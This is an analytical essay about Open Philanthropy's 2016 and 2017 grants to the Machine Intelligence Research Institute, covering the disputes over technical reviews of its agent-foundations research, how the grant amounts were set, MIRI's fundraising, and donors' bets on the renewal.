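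MIRI's work was already hard for most donors to judge because it was technical. MIRI now seemed to be claiming that even experts in the relevant fields could not appreciate it without long conversations with MIRI. Lewis doubted that the "inferential distance", the amount of background separating MIRI from its readers, could be so large. He struggled to imagine a fairer hearing than one from outside experts and two people who had worked with MIRI before, one of whom, Dewey, had studied the agenda at such length. To blame the result on misunderstanding, he wrote, made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He found it a simpler explanation that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing much good research. (He backed his pessimism with a $1,000 bet against the researcher Carl Shulman about Open Philanthropy's next review.)

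Soares replied that the gap with Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt didn't surprise him, because MIRI hadn't talked much with them about the reasons for its research. The gap with Dewey did, and it made him think that MIRI's intuitions were much less obvious than he had assumed. He said the gap might be real partly because MIRI had been thinking about these problems for over a decade, so its views rested on long chains of reasoning and on dead ends it had already explored. MIRI also deliberately picked topics that looked unimportant or intractable to academia and industry. Its unusual intuitions about formal questions had led it to the alignment problem before almost anyone else, he added, so they might well lead it to unusual research within that problem.

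These reasons are plausible, but a group that had spent a decade working in the wrong direction could give them too. The last is the strongest, because Open Philanthropy agreed that MIRI had been right early about alignment. But skill at noticing a neglected danger may not carry over to choosing the right mathematics to deal with it, which is a different skill.

Lewis also replied that even if MIRI did have valuable intuitions, it would have to turn them into papers, respect from other researchers and contact with industry. These would convince sceptics, he argued, and were probably also the only way the intuitions could have any effect. This argument is hard to answer because Soares had written in the post that MIRI aimed to seed the field with ideas that other researchers would use.

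Soares expected the task to get easier. He wrote that some alignment research already took the equivalent of several university courses to understand, but nobody had written the textbooks, and a small group of interested researchers could help MIRI produce them. He also accepted Lewis's scepticism as reasonable, and thought a donor who disliked risk was right to wait for clearer successes.

### Unclear explanations or unclear ideas?

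Soares blamed himself for much of the failure with Dewey. He acknowledged that he had explained himself badly and also that he "hadn't sufficiently clarified several concepts in my own head". The second admission matters more, because the reviews would reveal little about MIRI's ideas if only the explanation was bad. But if some of the ideas were unclear even to Soares, MIRI's executive director, then the people who couldn't follow the argument had noticed a real problem with the ideas.

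When Dewey explained his view of HRAD in 2017, he considered whether the reviewers had misunderstood the papers. He thought they had generally described the papers' questions, conclusions and intended link to AI risk accurately and thoughtfully. Some had found the work novel and impressive, especially the theorem-prover paper. He would have expected cruder summaries and more sweeping dismissals if poor communication or MIRI's standing outside academia had determined their opinions. He was only moderately confident that these factors hadn't determined the external reviewers' opinions, because he had had little contact with them. He knew the advisors' thinking much better, and their assessment was probably the biggest piece of evidence for his view that HRAD had won few supporters for good reason.

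His other argument compares HRAD with other parts of MIRI's work. Prominent AI researchers had taken up the problems of alignment, of specifying what people value, and of making systems accept correction. Stuart Russell had made alignment a central theme of his research. MIRI had promoted these topics in the same unusual style as HRAD and from the same position outside academia. If style and status had put researchers off HRAD, they should have put them off these topics too.

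Dewey also gave the best counterexample he knew, MIRI's work on decision theory. Based on conversations with a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated it, he was fairly sure it was a major step forward, yet hardly any professional philosophers had taken it up. So experts could overlook good work by MIRI. But he had found no comparable group of outsiders who had studied HRAD closely and come away impressed.

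The reviews mostly support Dewey, with some exceptions. The harshest external reviewer of the online learning paper misdescribed its main result, and the advisor on *Inductive Coherence* wrote that it was "very possible" they had misunderstood the result and misjudged it. Dewey's evidence is a good answer to anyone who says the reviewers didn't understand the papers. It is a weaker answer to Soares, because a reader can summarise a theorem perfectly without knowing why anyone wanted it, and MIRI's complaint was mainly about its reasons for doing the work, many of which it hadn't yet written down.

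### Cotton-Barratt's middle position

Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford mathematician active in effective altruism, took a middle position in late 2016, when he explained why he was donating to MIRI for the first time. He did not fully endorse its research, but he had been talking with its researchers for about three years and found Open Philanthropy's assessment of their progress "quite unfair".

He compared MIRI's output with that of mathematics doctoral students at Oxford. He found it plausible that some of the most talented would produce about as much, but he thought Open Philanthropy's wording implied a much lower standard. If he had told a bright student to work on AI safety, left them alone for one to three years and got back what MIRI had produced, he would have been ecstatic. He also thought the point about supervision confused two kinds of work, since a supervisor can help a student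 fill in the details of an established field much faster than anyone can lay the foundations of a new one. Like Soares, he gave a lot of credit for stating a problem in technical terms, after which the solution may not be hard.

Steinhardt, one of the reviewers, disputed the suggestion that they had cared mainly about theorems. He quoted external reviewers who had questioned whether MIRI's definitions captured the problem at all, and he argued that nobody can judge a definition apart from the theory built on it. Cotton-Barratt conceded that he hadn't been quite thorough enough. He had read these passages as complaints about unclear writing, but now agreed they were at least partly about the quality of the theory.

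He then described the remaining disagreement, in terms both sides could probably accept, as whether MIRI was building useful theory and explaining it badly or wasn't building anything useful. He gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, while Open Philanthropy suspected that if MIRI couldn't explain the value of its work, the work might not be very valuable.

He leaned towards MIRI because of his own experience. He took a failed explanation as some evidence against an idea, since natural, correct ideas tend to be easier to explain. But MIRI's researchers had repeatedly failed to convince him that decision theory mattered for AI safety, then succeeded more than a year later. If he was right to change his mind, they had at least once been right about something important before they could explain why. This is only one case, but Open Philanthropy's reviews could not have detected anything like it in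 a few months.

Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, replied that such disagreements are normal in a young field. She drew on Thomas Kuhn's account of the history of science, in which researchers in a new field start without shared foundations. At that stage, she wrote, the most that even good work can do is interest many readers who can't agree on its value. Cotton-Barratt largely agreed, but he valued clarity more than she seemed to. In his experience, people who try to explain an idea carefully often discover that they don't understand it, and the research improves as a result. He wanted MIRI to separate the reasons for a formal model from the results about it, and to say so openly when the reason was a "slightly incoherent intuition".

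### What would have changed their minds

Open Philanthropy planned a more thorough reassessment in two years. By then it wanted a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive results from the new machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. Dewey thought he was most likely to become more confident in HRAD if he saw people try to use a complete theory of reasoning to explain, predict or fix a problem in an actual AI system. He would also have thought better of HRAD if his preferred alternative, training systems to reason as people do, ran into serious trouble, or if HRAD gained more supporters among AI researchers, though he could not say how many it would take.

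During MIRI's public question session, someone also asked what would make people lose confidence in it. One participant said they would give up on MIRI if its research on aligned AI turned out not to be strong and its influence on academia and industry didn't grow. Another said they would lose confidence if they learned that academia and industry would do all the important work anyway, or that MIRI's research path was doomed. Neither mentioned reviews, and the first participant added that the strength of the research is hard to verify without a technical background. A donor therefore could not easily have used these conditions to decide when to stop giving.

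MIRI suggested that a layman who wanted to judge its work collect many pieces of indirect evidence, including some that hurt its case. It listed the praise for the theorem-prover paper and Aaronson's interest in logical induction, but also the reviewers' low opinion of the papers that led up to logical induction and the lack of any significant public endorsement from a leading decision theorist.

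Soares hoped that people would eventually be able to judge MIRI's mathematical intuitions by whether it solved the problems it had chosen. In 2015 he had named five large open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. MIRI now counted logical induction as serious progress on two or perhaps three of them. He had also set a benchmark he called very ambitious, to develop by 2020 a version of AIXI that fully accounts for being part of the world it reasons about, but MIRI did not meet it.

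## Why the grant was $500,000 and why it grew in 2017

Because of the reviews, Open Philanthropy decided not to fund MIRI's fastest possible growth, but the reviews didn't indicate a particular smaller sum. Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky thought they could defend any figure between $0 and $1.5 million a year, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the three had difficulty choosing one.

### What $1.5 million a year would have paid for

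MIRI did not need the grant to stay open. Its finances at the time of the investigation looked like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Income in 2015 | $1.6 million |
| Expenses in 2015 | $1.65 million |
| Reserves | $2.4–2.6 million |
| Projected expenses for 2016 | $1.8–2 million |
| Expected revenue for 2016, without Open Philanthropy | $1.6–2 million |

On these projections, MIRI would have finished 2016 between $400,000 short and $200,000 ahead without a grant. It also had more than a year's spending in reserve, so the grant would mostly pay for growth.

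Soares told Open Philanthropy that he wanted MIRI to grow to a budget of $3–4 million a year, which would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. If MIRI also had two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. He would spend any further money on prizes for open technical questions in AI safety, for which MIRI wanted $5 million.

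Adding $1.5 million to MIRI's expected revenue gives $3.1–3.5 million, which is within Soares's range. Open Philanthropy would probably have committed to $1.5 million a year for two years, or $3 million in all, and it expected MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers as a result. That is $250,000 to $375,000 a year for each extra researcher, including other costs of growth. At that rate, $500,000 would pay for one or two researchers for a year.

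### A figure chosen as a signal

Open Philanthropy chose the amount it felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It thought $500,000 a year was consistent with seeing substantial value in MIRI without endorsing it enough to meet all its needs. The amount was also close to what it expected to give good academics in the field, though not the very best. It said it did not consider MIRI's research alone as valuable as theirs, but MIRI's other contributions made up a substantial part of its worth.

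In December 2016 Open Philanthropy published its staff's giving suggestions for individual donors, and both Dewey and Beckstead suggested MIRI. Dewey, one of the three people behind the grant decision, described the size of the grant as "fairly arbitrary". He was still unsure what level of support was best, and he advised donors not to treat Open Philanthropy's funding as decisive evidence. His advice is consistent with Open Philanthropy having sized the grant to express its opinion if that opinion was very uncertain, but donors couldn't tell how uncertain it was from the amount alone.

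Beckstead wrote that Christiano and Carl Shulman, two people he trusted greatly on this topic, had argued to him that the grant should have been larger. He noted that both had connections to MIRI and weren't wholly impartial. Some others he trusted were very unenthusiastic about MIRI's work, and he expected them to say less in public. He also wrote that he tended to favour larger grants to organisations like MIRI than the other decision-makers did.

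### The reasons for giving anything

Open Philanthropy gave partly because it doubted its own assessment. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could do a lot of good, especially since traditional funders were unlikely to support it. But this argument is flawed because it gets stronger the less a funder understands. Open Philanthropy limited how long it would rely on the argument, saying that it probably wouldn't keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

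Open Philanthropy also hoped to increase the number of technical researchers who think carefully about AI safety. It expected that MIRI generally wouldn't draw them away from places where they might do more good, such as the leading AI laboratories, though it was not yet clear what safety work those laboratories would produce. MIRI would also add variety to the field, because it gave catastrophic accidents an unusually high probability and was pessimistic about building general, robust safety measures. Open Philanthropy thought the field would benefit from having some people look for ways that standard approaches could go wrong.

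MIRI might also improve, since most of its researchers were fairly recent hires and it had not yet finished the paper on logical induction. Open Philanthropy thought it might rate work on the new machine learning agenda more highly than work on agent foundations, but it wasn't sure that MIRI had much to add in an area closer to what other researchers already did.

MIRI's early writing on the alignment problem was an important reason for the grant. The technical advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI should get some support in recognition of it. MIRI had also helped other researchers and organisations get started, including two that Open Philanthropy now funded, the Center for Applied Rationality and the summer programme SPARC. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI might well do more good in such hard-to-predict ways. That prospect is less certain because much of MIRI's earlier success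 came from explaining ideas and building a community, before it turned to technical research.

Part of the grant was payment for the many hours MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy believed they had put in several times as much effort as charities typically do when GiveWell pays them to take part in an evaluation. Good Ventures' *GiveWell — Top Charity “Participation” Grants* (2016) gives the 2017 rate for those payments as $100,000 for each promising charity that completed the first round. Three times that would be $300,000, or 60 percent of MIRI's grant. Open Philanthropy published no such calculation and wrote only that payment for time would not justify the full amount. It also expected to ask for much more of MIRI's time in future.

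In December, Dewey ranked the main reasons for individual donors. He put first that MIRI was ready to use more money and worked only on AI risk, because he knew of very few such opportunities. He ranked its unusual outlook second, the uncertainty of the assessment third, and the chance that its research would improve last.

### Reservations about MIRI's conduct and contacts

Some of Open Philanthropy's reservations were about MIRI's conduct rather than the reviewed papers. It thought that MIRI often communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways, and that this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It believed that others were reluctant to work on AI risk because they feared being associated with MIRI. It also wrote, without giving examples, that some unprofessional behaviour by MIRI's staff had created similar risks, and it saw potential for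 more harm of this kind.

These complaints weaken one of the reasons for the grant. Open Philanthropy wanted more people to work on AI safety, and it credited MIRI with inspiring some of them. If MIRI's manner also kept others away, its net effect on the size of the field could be much smaller than the number of people it inspired. Open Philanthropy didn't estimate either number.

Open Philanthropy was also concerned that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia and, except for Jessica Taylor, a recent hire, very little practical experience of machine learning. Its intuition was that safety research works best when researchers stay close to the most advanced machine learning. But much of what made MIRI's outlook unusual came from working apart from the mainstream, so closer contact might reduce the variety of approaches that Open Philanthropy was paying for.

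### Reading the amount as a verdict

The reasons for giving depend on the technical reviews to very different degrees:

| Reason for giving | Does it depend on the technical reviews? |
|---|---|
| Doubt about Open Philanthropy's own assessment | Yes, because it applies only if the reviews left the question open |
| More researchers and more varied approaches | Mostly no, provided that some of them do useful work |
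| Possible improvement | Partly, because the reviews set a low starting point but left out the machine learning agenda |
| Early work on the alignment problem | No |
| Payment for time spent on the review | No |
| Readiness to use more money, and values close to Open Philanthropy's | No |

A reader therefore can't infer from the $500,000 how highly the research was rated. Whatever the reviewers thought of the papers, Open Philanthropy would have owed MIRI something for its time and wanted to recognise its early work, and the complaints about MIRI's conduct would have remained. The reviews mostly explain why MIRI didn't receive another $1 million a year, since Open Philanthropy wrote that its reservations about agent foundations were the primary reason for turning down the larger figure.

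Gregory Lewis, the doctor who criticised MIRI under its fundraising post, noted that many of the reasons for the grant had little to do with research and called the grant "hardly a ringing endorsement". He also compared it with Open Philanthropy's $5.5 million for a new centre at the University of California, Berkeley. He was right that a funder impressed by the research would have relied on it more to justify the grant. But the comparison is weaker evidence, because the size of each grant reflects how much the recipient could use as well as how good its work was.

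### The autumn fundraiser

MIRI began its annual fundraiser on September 16, ten days after announcing the grant. It needed other donors as much as before, since MIRI had said that its growth plans assumed their continued support. Its basic target was $750,000, and by the close on October 31 it had raised $589,248 from 251 donors, according to MIRI's own page for the appeal. (It later corrected the total to $595,947.)

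The appeal had looked much worse four days before it ended. MIRI had raised only about $384,000, which Soares estimated was 35 to 60 percent of what he would have expected based on past fundraisers. He could think of many reasons for donors to hold back, but it would worry him if they expected Open Philanthropy to take over MIRI's funding or thought Open Philanthropy wanted them to give less.

Lewis suspected that the write-up was partly responsible. Donors might have taken Open Philanthropy's critical support as an argument against further growth, and given only enough to keep MIRI's revenue at its previous level. Or a mixed assessment from a respected organisation might simply have made them less enthusiastic, so that they gave some of their money elsewhere. He also allowed that donors might have been waiting for each other, each intending to give only if the others didn't.

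MIRI's donation totals can't distinguish between these two guesses. Donors may have given less because Open Philanthropy had a great deal of money, in which case a grant of the same size with a very positive review might have had the same effect. Or they may have given less because the reviews made them lose confidence in the research.

MIRI preferred a more ordinary explanation. Its best guess, in *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), was that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year to decide. MIRI had replaced its usual summer and winter appeals with a single autumn appeal, and preliminary data weakly suggested that many of its winter donors hadn't given yet. But it could not rule out a significant decline in support.

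By December 22, late donations had closed the gap of about $160,000. MIRI (2017) put its 2016 revenue at $2,285,200, up from $1,584,109 in 2015. It received about $430,000 in December, more than in either of the previous two Decembers, when it had been running a winter fundraiser. Excluding Open Philanthropy's grant, the year's total was $1,785,200, near the middle of the $1.6–2 million MIRI had expected from other sources.

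That makes a collapse in support very unlikely, but the reviews may still have had an effect. The total includes $300,000 that one donor, Blake Borgeson, gave before MIRI announced the grant. Without that gift as well, the total falls to $1,485,200, and MIRI's forecast may or may not have included the gift. The strong December is also hard to interpret. MIRI thought that public posts recommending it might have encouraged some donors, and Dewey and Beckstead had written two of them. Open Philanthropy's staff may have discouraged donors in September and then encouraged them in December. MIRI published no survey of donors' reasons.

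### The renewal test

In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, and Dewey expected the amount to stay the same. For another renewal after two years, MIRI would probably need a stronger case for its research, impressive machine learning results or some other new benefit.

The last option made the test fairly loose, because MIRI could have passed by training good researchers for other organisations, even if nobody's opinion of its theorems improved. But elsewhere in the write-up, Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to keep renewing without a stronger case for the research itself. It didn't explain what it would do if MIRI met only one of these conditions.

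### The early renewal

In October 2017, fourteen months after the first award, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the first grant and not far below the maximum it had considered and rejected in 2016, about $1.5 million a year for two years.

Open Philanthropy arrived at $1.25 million a year by a new rule of thumb, which was to support about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the amount was half of MIRI's conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. The increase also depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, so that the organisation wouldn't depend too heavily on one funder. Its 2016 grant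 had come to about 22 percent of MIRI's revenue. It was now giving MIRI about the largest share it normally gave any organisation, and was open to giving more if MIRI's plans and other income grew.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for acting early. It had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors, and the machine learning community generally, regarded the researcher as outstanding. Until then, Open Philanthropy had found nobody with comparable credentials who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work.

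The other reason for the increase was that Open Philanthropy worried less about signalling. In 2016 it had made few grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI might have looked like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach. In its review of 2017, it counted about $40 million in grants on AI risk that year, including $30 million to OpenAI. MIRI's $3.75 million was less than a tenth of the total. It still stood out among the technical grants, making up more than half of the $6.5 million that went to MIRI and groups at Berkeley and Stanford.

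If Open Philanthropy had kept the first grant smaller for fear of sending the wrong signal, some of the increase would have followed even if its opinion of the research hadn't changed. It never said how much of the increase was due to the review and how much to the change in its other grants.

The balance of its technical advisors' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But the case that the research had a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable had become "much more robust", considering how different it was from other work on AI safety. This is a much weaker claim than saying the research would probably help, but it can matter just as much to a funder that backs long shots. If the chance of a very valuable result rises from 5 to 10 percent, the expected value of paying for the research doubles, even though most people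 would call someone who gave either figure sceptical.

The increase required little change of mind, as Dewey's view in 2017 shows. Despite his 10 percent estimate for HRAD, he was excited to support some of it, partly because other funders and AI researchers were likely to neglect it. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether HRAD was more important than it seemed, and he was ambivalent about paying to expand that work.

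MIRI had also not clearly passed the test from 2016. In its own review of that year, it reported less progress than expected on making AI systems tolerate errors and on specifying what people value, the two areas the machine learning agenda focused on. The favourable review was about a result in agent foundations. It gave Open Philanthropy better evidence of technical quality, but Open Philanthropy was still not persuaded that the research was relevant.

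### Who won the bets

Lewis had bet Shulman $1,000 at even odds, with the winner choosing a charity to receive the money. Lewis would win unless Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI rated its research more highly. After the renewal, he conceded in an update to his comment under MIRI's fundraising post, describing himself as "wiser, albeit poorer". Shulman chose MIRI as the recipient. Lewis took some comfort that MIRI was doing better on a crucial problem than he had supposed.

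The terms favoured Shulman in one respect, because the first evaluation had been so critical that the next could be more positive and still sceptical, as it was. He was also probably better placed to predict the outcome, since he was among those who had pressed Beckstead for a larger grant.

Lewis lost a second bet on the same news. According to *Bet Payoff 1* (2017), a LessWrong post by the winner, Lewis had bet that within two years Open Philanthropy would report neither more confidence in MIRI's impact nor a larger grant. It reported both within four months. The winner thought they had disagreed because they trusted different experts. Lewis relied on academic journals and leading researchers, so he gave heavy weight to MIRI's lack of major publications, while the winner thought MIRI might be ahead of the journals on this subject.

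The discussion under the post turned to a puzzle in Beckstead's advice to donors. He had written in December 2016 that his views on AI risk had moved closer to Yudkowsky's, that he wouldn't be too surprised if they kept moving, and that giving more to MIRI was an appropriate response. A commenter objected that a consistent reasoner can't expect to be persuaded in a particular direction. In symbols,

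E[probability tomorrow] = probability today,

so someone who gives an idea a 10 percent chance but expects on average to give it 20 percent next year should raise the figure now. The winner answered that a grant takes more deliberation than a change of mind. A programme officer might already expect to recommend more money to MIRI while the organisation was still working through its process. If so, the bets were partly about how quickly Open Philanthropy would act on what some of its staff already believed.

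### One favourable review against the earlier ones

The new review covered a different result from the published reviews, so it doesn't contradict them. In research, a single outstanding result can be worth more than many adequate ones, so one enthusiastic review from a well-qualified reviewer was a good reason to reconsider whether MIRI could produce first-rate technical work. The review also weakens the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student, which Open Philanthropy had made before it could read a finished paper on logical induction.

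The review should count for less as evidence on whether agent foundations would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy didn't name the reviewer or quote the review in its account of the renewal, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer was enthusiastic about the mathematics or about its use in safety. The technical advisors had considered the safety question at length and remained sceptical on balance.

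It also matters how many people Open Philanthropy had asked. Suppose (the numbers are only for illustration) that a leading researcher would rave about potentially very valuable work 20 percent of the time and about ordinary work 5 percent of the time, and that a funder starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the work is of the valuable kind. The funder's estimate after one rave depends on how many equally qualified researchers had read the same work without raving:

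| Researchers who read it and did not rave | Estimate after one rave |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 9 | 9% |

If nine other readers were unimpressed, one enthusiastic reader would leave the funder slightly more doubtful than before. Open Philanthropy said that it hadn't previously found a comparable person who was as excited about MIRI's work. This implies that it had been looking, but it didn't say how many people it had consulted or which results they had seen. People who had read only the earlier papers shouldn't count as unimpressed by logical induction. Open Philanthropy was therefore sensible to say that it wouldn't generally make a comparable grant to any laboratory on the strength of one such review.

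Later grants depended even less on any single reviewer. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a new grant, which eventually came to $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. In 2020 it granted MIRI $7,703,750, more than fifteen times the first grant.
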